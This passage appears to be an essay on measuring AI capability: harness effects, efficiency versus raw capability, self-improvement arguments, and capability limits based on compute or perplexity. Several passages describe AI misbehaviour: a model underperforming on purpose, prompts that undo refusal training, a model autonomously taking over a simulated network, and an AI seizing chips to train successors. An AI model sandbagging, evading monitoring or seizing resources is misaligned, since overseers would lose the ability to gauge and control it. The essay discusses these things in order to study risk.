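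Yudkowsky's reply is about evidence, and we can get evidence of what an idle system can do. An engineer could find good chess moves in Deep Blue's memory, or plug in a screen to display them. A screen attached to a tree would stay blank. So the two differ even when neither is doing anything, because they would behave differently if someone connected them to a screen. But a tree wired to a chess computer would also play well, so the latent reading needs a rule about what we may connect. The dispute over fair harnesses is about the same rule.

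The reader also imagined a machine that works out what its user wants and recommends a nearly ideal plan, but has no preferences of its own. On the exerted reading, this machine's intelligence depends on whether anyone takes its advice.

### The computational part

John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "ability" makes this a definition of what a system can do rather than what it does, and "computational part" excludes resources such as hands and money. Without an operator to move its pieces, Deep Blue lacks part of the ability to win a chess game, but it still has the computational part.

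It is harder to say where the computational part ends. In *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, an online discussion, one participant accepts that Legg and Hutter's formula treats money as part of the environment, but points out that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person. The participant also suggests that intelligence helps an agent choose good plans and carry them out, while charisma and wealth mostly help carry them out.

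Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent without having a goal or any wish to use its intelligence. But they set such intelligence aside because it would be "unobservable" and "of no practical consequence". Their formula still measures something between what an agent can do and what it does. It adds up the rewards the agent would earn across environments, including ones it will never enter. It doesn't consider what the agent would do if it tried harder, so an agent that ignores rewards gets no credit for being able to earn them.

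### What it would do if it tried

In philosophy, the *conditional analysis* of ability goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. On this account, anyone who would succeed at something if they tried is able to do it. A pianist asleep on a train can play the piano in this sense.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted this analysis to machine learning models. They wanted an account that requires reliable success, allows for failures caused by poor conditions, and gives no credit for coincidences. Their example of a coincidence is Kevin, who correctly sorts a set of vases into genuine Ming and forgeries. If Kevin has seen those vases before and memorized their labels, his success is not evidence that he can detect forgeries. Language models can also memorize test answers. Researchers found that GPT-4 had memorized much of a standard set of questions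 about cause and effect.

On one account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include the prompt, the software around the model and the method of choosing its output. A model is trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task, so trying doesn't require a will.

Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first part of the test, and one told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would fail the second. A model can pass both parts and still get the sum wrong, so it can try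 to add without succeeding.

This resembles a view of goals that the computer scientist Rich Sutton took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak summarizes the view as saying that a system has a goal when its outcomes are a more useful guide to its behaviour than its mechanism is. Someone living in a house is better off thinking of the thermostat as aiming for a temperature, while a technician repairing it is better off thinking about its parts. Whether a model is trying may likewise depend partly on what the observer needs to predict.

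This distinction explains why different techniques raise scores. A few solved examples in the prompt show a model which task to attempt, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it attempts the task. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it attempts them, which is why a clever prompt can often bring the behaviour back. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, the whole product would lack the ability but the model inside would keep it, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile.

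The two readings can give very different figures for the same test. Suppose a model tries on 40 of 100 questions, gets 38 of those right, and gets the other 62 questions wrong. Its score is 38% overall but 95% on the questions it tries. The 95% would overstate its ability if it tried only on the easy questions, and Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts.

A harder case for them is a model whose training works so well that no prompt can make it try. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but we would probably say that training had removed the ability. Philosophers know the same problem from people, such as a dancer who can't dance when she tries to because trying makes her nervous. One repair is to require that some action open to the agent would lead to success. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest treating an action as open to the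 extent that the model is likely to take it.

### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a similar distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is how it behaves when asked to use that knowledge. For example, English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" although they know the right form, and they lose track of long sentences because their memory is limited.

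Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect the floating object to fall. Their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they drop their toys, but a test that only requires looking avoids that obstacle. Removing an obstacle can also show that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract wasn't the main problem.

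Firestone applies this method to programs that classify pictures. These programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and some of them confidently label a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. That looks like a very unhuman mistake, but when Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance. Researchers can also give a machine human limits, such as blurred vision, or give people and machines different materials suited to each.

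Nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find very easy. Neither a shortage of labels nor human limits could explain this, so Firestone takes it as a real difference between people and those networks.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. Researchers who excuse human mistakes as performance errors but count every machine mistake as a lack of competence will underestimate the machine.

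### How much conditions change the score

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts improvements from many techniques on one scale. The scale, *compute-equivalent gain*, is the factor by which developers would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was at least 20.

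| Technique | Gain on its best benchmarks | Extra training | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Using tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

Training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth an estimated factor of more than 67 on maths benchmarks. When the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the estimate rose above 2,000 on two of the benchmarks, but running the model then took at least 64 times as much computation.

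These are rough estimates from other researchers' results on particular benchmarks. A calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas more training tends to help with nearly everything. The models are old, and developers have since built several of these techniques into their products. But the estimates show how far a model's first test results could fall short of what it could do with a little extra work.

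This problem persists with better models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three harnesses on questions that require browsing and reading files. One harness alternated between reasoning and acting, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before starting. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 6. Opus gained more from the structured harnesses on these questions than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the harness.

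The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. The simplest harness also had different web tools, so the way it organized the work may not explain the whole gap. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the gaps might be different with it on.

Starace also cites a larger difference, reported by Pimpale and colleagues (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little effort to bring out its abilities, and 62.2% with more. Another study Starace cites, Ndzomga (2026), compared 33 harnesses and found that the choice of harness changed the scores but left the ranking of the models fairly stable. A poor choice of harness may therefore distort the scores without changing the ranking much.

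*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about one test set-up unless it says how the testers drew the ability out. METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds for this reason. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two or three weeks of an engineer's time adapting harnesses to two of the models and less on the others, so the bounds may be closer to the truth for some models than for others. If a model underperforms deliberately, more work on the harness might not reveal what it can do.

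A test score is a safe lower bound on a model's ability only if the success came from the model itself. Memorized answers, cheating and a harness that contains its designers' solution can all push the score above that ability.

### Inferring capacity from results

A single failed task doesn't show which ability was missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that must reach a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent has to understand that the reward still exists, remember which wall hides it, and find a way there. If it fails but does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, it probably doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

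Burden and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical model called a *measurement layout*. They list what each task demands and which abilities the agent might have, then write equations for how these combine to produce success. They also include biases, such as a preference for turning left, and a term for unexplained errors. A computer then uses the agent's successes and failures to infer the levels of ability that would make those results likely.

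They applied it to 68 agents on 69 tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. Distant rewards demand more navigation and small ones demand better vision. In a simplified version of their equations, an S-shaped curve converts the gap between each ability and the task's demand into a chance of success. The layout multiplies the chances for navigation and vision because navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. An agent whose navigation and vision each exceed the demand by one unit has a 73% chance of managing each part, and so a 53% chance of getting the reward. If the reward shrinks until the agent's vision falls one unit short, its chance of getting the reward drops to 20%.

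A layout can separate two agents with similar totals and different weaknesses, which a capability curve can't do because it plots success against a single scale of difficulty. A layout also needs results from only one agent, whereas factor analysis needs a population. But the results depend on the researchers listing the right abilities and choosing suitable equations. If an agent refused every task with a red wall and the layout had no term for this, the computer would attribute the failures to weak abilities or random error. The tasks also limit what the layout can measure. The best agent succeeded 99% of the time, so its estimated abilities reached the top of both scales, and harder tasks might have shown that it could do more.

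Researchers can also supply what a model lacks. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares three success rates for models that handle images and text: the ordinary rate, the rate when the model receives the correct results of earlier steps, and the rate when it receives false ones. Suppose a model calculates the area of a shape in a picture correctly 40% of the time, but 90% of the time when given the side lengths. Its main weakness is probably reading the picture, and the ordinary rate badly understates its skill at geometry.

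*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions, without assuming a hidden ability behind it. A single failure therefore proves little. This definition makes claims about capability easier to check, but it gives less guidance about untested conditions. A layout, by contrast, can predict how an agent will do on a new combination of demands if the layout's equations are right.

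### Capacity and the budget

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one correct answer. If a program can recognize a correct answer, the two together will almost always solve the problem. If the model instead has to submit its most common answer, and it gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, it will almost always fail. Its measured success rate could be 5%, 99% or close to zero, depending on how many attempts we allow and how the final answer is chosen.

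With no limit on attempts, nearly anything becomes possible. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks each piece of its text at random. If it has 50,000 pieces to choose from, it will produce any particular ten-piece answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Legg and Hutter note that a person may also succeed without much intelligence, either eventually, by trying a vast number of solutions, or immediately, because of experience. They conclude that intelligence lies in learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

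*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's ability for a fixed computing budget, sorting tasks by the model's chance of success within that budget. Tasks the model has almost no chance of completing count as impossible, those with a chance above a threshold count as within its ability, and the rest lie in between. The threshold separates reliable success from lucky guesses, but someone has to choose both the threshold and the budget.

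When people say that someone can do something, they usually assume a limit on time and other resources, though they rarely state it. Someone who needs a dictionary and an hour for every sentence can't speak French, even if every sentence comes out right. Harding and Sharadin treat the time Kevin has to look at each vase as one of the conditions of his test. Their definition requires only that some set of conditions leads to success, so it would need a limit on those conditions to exclude absurdly generous ones.

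The effort spent drawing out an ability also needs a limit, because enough further training could turn a weak model into a strong one, which Harding and Sharadin would call a different model. They accept success after a small amount of training as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and suggest that the computation required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

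A measure of raw capability can leave resource use out of the score and still need a limit on resources. Exhaustive search, for example, would play perfect chess, but only with unlimited time. McCarthy thought that chess programs substituted computation for understanding and that better-designed programs would need far less computation, which is a judgement about efficiency. Whether a program can play chess at all within an hour is a question about its capability, which is defined partly by that time limit.

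Some systems can't do certain tasks on any budget. A simple thermostat can't play chess no matter how long it runs, because it has no way to represent the board. For most other systems, testers could report success at several budgets, along with the harness they used and the time they spent adapting it. A customer with a dollar to spend on computation and a laboratory with a thousand could then each look up the result for their budget.

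## Efficiency and raw capability in arguments about AI risk

People may fear that AI will overpower them, that it will improve itself too fast for anyone to react, or that dangerous abilities will spread to people who misuse them. These fears depend on different quantities.

The danger that an AI could overpower people depends only on its raw capability, however much electricity it wastes, as long as the resources it needs exist. An AI that needs more chips than the world contains can't threaten anyone.

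Whether an AI can rapidly improve itself depends on returns, meaning how much each extra unit of research or computation adds to its ability to do more research. The AI could start out very inefficient, as long as its improvements then came faster and faster.

The spread of dangerous abilities depends on their price. If an attack costs $10 million in computing, only governments and large organizations can afford it. If the price falls to $100, almost anyone can, even if the best AI hasn't improved.

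Evidence about a system's efficiency can be useless for judging its raw capability. GPT-6 Astra cost about 16 times as much per ARC-AGI-3 game as a human tester. That affects how many people could afford to use it for such work, but not whether it can do the work.

### One word for two quantities

Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft used "intelligence" for both efficiency and raw capability. By their definition, the extra hardware they described would add optimization power, not intelligence. This step of their argument depends on optimization power, because that is how an AI gets its way.

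Much of the argument about AI risk still holds if it is stated in terms of raw capability instead of efficiency. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) warns of a "computing overhang". Researchers might take decades to find the right software while computers kept getting cheaper, so the first human-level AI could run on a huge amount of hardware. Such an AI could be powerful even if it used each computer far less efficiently than a person uses a brain.

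The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, without counting resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An AI that improves by adding computers moves closer to this standard, while Deep Blue fails it because it only plays chess. The definition suits concerns that AI could overpower humans. It is less useful for predicting how fast an AI could improve or how many people could afford one, because a superintelligence could use resources efficiently or very wastefully.

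Yudkowsky came to a similar view of his own phrase, "efficient cross-domain optimization". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he says he invented it for other purposes and that it may not suit discussions of rapid self-improvement, partly because historical records don't show how small a target in a search space someone has hit. He adds that if a machine can surround a star with solar collectors, it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent.

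### Does capability bring power?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, because that definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power mostly comes from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people cooperate. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Training AI to be good at coding or science therefore needn't make it powerful. Patel expects automated companies to beat their rivals in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

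A measure of intelligence can hold authority constant because authority is an external resource, like the village idiot's bank account. But someone who fears being overpowered cares about everything an AI could bring about, including what it could do with authority it acquired. One commenter replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could work together towards shared goals, and that one system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills. His argument is a good reason not to infer political power from high scores in mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI will lack power. If automated companies outcompete all the others, they will control a lot of money and labour.

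A different objection is that no AI could be much better than people at anything important, because the work needed to solve hard problems grows too quickly with their size. A salesman who starts in one of 10 cities, visits the rest and returns home has 181,440 possible routes. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checks every route can therefore handle only a few more cities if it becomes a thousand times faster. If most important problems are like this, the best AI will solve slightly larger ones than people can, gain slightly more from them, and make little difference to the world.

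Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, disputes almost every step of the argument that computational complexity limits AI. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The theory also leaves out, by design, how fast a particular machine runs, so one solver can be far ahead of another even if difficulty grows at the same rate for both.

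Slightly better performance can also bring much larger rewards. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2,882. By the usual rating formula, Komodo would score 94% in single games against him and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Gwern assumes that each extra neuron added less than the one before, but people still came to dominate the planet.

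Gwern ends with a parable in which two worms in a compost heap argue about whether cleverer animals are possible. One says that a larger brain would need far too much food. The other replies that bigger animals could be less efficient and still win, provided that the benefit of extra neurons exceeds what it takes to feed them. Builders then flatten the heap to make a road. The parable shows why the fear of being overpowered by AI doesn't depend on AI being efficient, but it isn't evidence of how capable AI will become. Gwern accepts that anyone who wants to infer limits on AI from its computing resources has to work out how computation affects performance, and how performance affects money, war and politics. Anyone predicting that AI will take over has to work out the same things.

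### Reinvesting intelligence

An AI that is good at research could become better at it by designing better algorithms, earning money to buy more computers, or building faster ones. Yudkowsky calls this *cognitive reinvestment* and thinks the main unknown is how large the returns are.

He illustrates the importance of small differences with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a chain reaction leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because some of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

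Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. If 1,024 units of work yield log₂(1,024), or 10, units of improvement, reinvesting those 10 units raises the total yield only to log₂(1,034), or about 10.01, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the economy gradually, and each system contributes only a small part of the progress. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, without waiting for new factories.

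An explosion doesn't require research to stay easy. Yudkowsky considers a naive calculation in which human researchers double computer speed every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The series adds up to 36 months, by which time the speed would be infinite. He doesn't believe this literally, since physical limits would intervene. We can make the example more realistic by letting each doubling need more research than the last:

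| Research needed, compared with previous doubling | First three doublings (months) |
|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5 |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1 |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18 |
| 3 times as much | 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the second row, research has diminishing returns, so the same amount of work produces less progress each time. Progress still accelerates because the researchers speed up by more than the problems get harder. Acceleration therefore requires progress per month to grow, but not progress per unit of research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from data on past progress that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns in this way.

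In Bostrom's version of the same idea, the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by "recalcitrance". He uses optimization power to mean the skilled design effort going into the system, rather than a count of bits, and recalcitrance to mean how hard the system is to improve. An AI's progress accelerates if its contribution to the effort grows faster than the recalcitrance.

The historical evidence about returns is mixed. Yudkowsky notes that chess programs need exponentially more computation for each equal gain in rating. But better software let Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above Deep Blue's with about a fifth of the computation. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but he suspects that each year's progress has stayed roughly constant. On the other hand, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take evolution ten times as long as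 the step before it. He concludes that there is no single law of returns, and that forecasters should model how each kind of investment produces results.

The table also leaves out bottlenecks other than thinking. Faster researchers may still have to wait for experiments, which is why TasteVal measures how well AI models use experimental computation. And an AI might choose not to improve itself if that would take too many resources. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggests that a rational agent could do better by pursuing its goals with the intelligence it has, or by buying better sensors. This is possible, but AI companies already pay for improvements, so they may improve an AI even if it would not choose to improve itself.

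Naam has argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, each AI will design a less impressive successor and progress will die out. Gwern answers that an AI could at least copy itself, so its successors needn't get worse, and that Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computation. An AI that needed more computers for each improvement could try to get them.

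### How much room for improvement?

Yudkowsky estimates that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times the minimum heat that physics requires at room temperature. He infers that thought could run at least a million times faster without any exotic kind of computer.

The engineer Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, replies that a physical minimum is a poor guide to what anyone can build. A car can be well designed even though it travels far below the speed of light. Cannell instead judges designs against the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another, and he thinks the brain is close to it. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, and that a millionfold saving would leave too little energy for each operation to be reliable in an ordinary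 computer. Computers that avoid erasing information could use less energy, but would probably be slower, larger or much harder to build.

Software might still improve, but Cannell argues that evolution and human researchers have both searched widely and arrived at similar neural networks, so a design thousands of times better would have to be very unusual for both to have missed it. He also estimated in 2023 that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. An AI that seized all of the roughly one million high-end AI chips in the world at that time could have performed about 10²⁶ operations a day. At the upper estimate, it would have needed about a day to train a successor at its own level, and perhaps ten times as much computation to train a better one. Chip production has grown since then, so these limits are now looser.

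If Cannell is right, the most extreme forecasts of AI self-improvement, over hours or days, become unlikely. His argument is a much weaker answer to the fear that AI could overpower people. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. An AI running there could do the work of 50,000 people even if it were a thousand times less energy-efficient than a brain. Slower improvement would give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't limit what the AI could eventually do.

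Chollet made a broader objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), two years before he published his own measure. He argued that intelligence depends on its situation, which includes a body, an environment, other people, and a culture's tools and knowledge. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive long on the sea floor. He also argued that most of our problem-solving ability lies in civilization rather than in individual brains, so improving one brain, or one AI, wouldn't start an intelligence explosion. He accepted that civilization improves itself, but thought science progresses at a roughly steady rate even though the effort put into it grows exponentially.

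Some of Yudkowsky's evidence supports this objection. He points out that human brains have stayed essentially the same throughout recorded history, so all the technological progress in that time came from accumulated knowledge, better tools and larger populations. But the right situation isn't enough either, since the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky was raised by humans and still didn't learn grammar. Situation and brain both matter, so improving either can help.

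Today's AI models also have far more to draw on than an isolated brain. They have learned from a large part of what people have written, and they use software, search engines and laboratory data made for people. Chollet's objection is therefore strongest against an AI that improves in isolation, and weaker against one that works inside a company with thousands of staff and customers, though such an AI would have to wait for those people.

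### Falling prices

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had been falling about 40-fold a year. On other tests and at other levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. At 40-fold a year, a task that costs $10 million today would cost $250,000 after one year and $6,250 after two.

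The price per word of output can exaggerate how much costs have fallen, because newer models often write far more words before they answer. Measuring the cost of a whole task avoids this problem. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network without human help in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the quickest run cost $50.

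These costs are for a model with its safeguards switched off, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The simulation also had no security team, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An attacker who used the public version against a defended company would face other obstacles and probably higher costs. But computing costs of this size would stop very few people, so safeguards and access to the model matter much more than price here.

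Safeguards are much harder to keep on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. How long these models take to catch up with closed ones therefore affects how long a company can control a dangerous ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap also applied to this test, defenders would have about six months to prepare before an open-weight model could do the same.

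Even when an open-weight model with a given ability is free to download after a short lag, it can still be too expensive for most people to run, because the largest of these models need costly hardware. Further efficiency gains would remove that obstacle too.

### Legal thresholds in training computation

Some laws identify potentially dangerous models by the computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

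Better training methods weaken such thresholds. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, a developer could build an equally capable one two years later with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁴, which is well below the European threshold.

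Techniques that improve a model after training widen the gap. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, on the benchmark where step-by-step reasoning helped most, it could let a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵. Only the second model would be above the threshold.

Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, and the AI Act lets the European Commission do this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its other features make it risky. But computing gets cheaper at the same time, so a lower threshold would cover more and more developers, including many whose models are far behind the best. Training computation works better as a first filter than as a measure of danger, because developers can estimate it before they start training.

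### Limiting capability by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that takes account of better training methods. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow, and *perplexity* expresses the same quantity in a different form:

*loss in bits = average of log₂(1 ÷ probability given to the actual next token)*

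*perplexity = 2^loss*

If a model gives each actual token a probability of one eighth, its loss is 3 bits and its perplexity is 8. The loss is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model, so a lower loss means better compression. As with Kolmogorov complexity, finding patterns in the text allows a shorter description.

Pachocki suggested that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, broadened the idea's purpose. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards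 in place before each increase in capability.

A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a limit on computation. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the model's perplexity stays the same, so the limit still applies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

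Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that it covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the later reinforcement learning stage, where the model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

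The Japanese news site oaoage lists some of the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with a higher index meaning a more capable model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Under a limit on loss, o1 would have counted as no more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores well below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have almost the same loss, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.

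Another drawback is that companies can change the figure through their choice of training data or test format. As an extreme example, Ivanov notes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Companies also measure loss on their own code. As oaoage points out, this means outsiders can compare how fast the companies' loss curves fall but not the loss values themselves. Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

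Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a strict limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods. He thinks halving the speed could still be worthwhile.

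According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two bear on whether AI could overpower people, and the third on whether it could improve itself rapidly. None of them measures how much it costs to use an ability that already exists. A limit on the best models could delay new dangerous abilities while existing ones kept getting cheaper to use.
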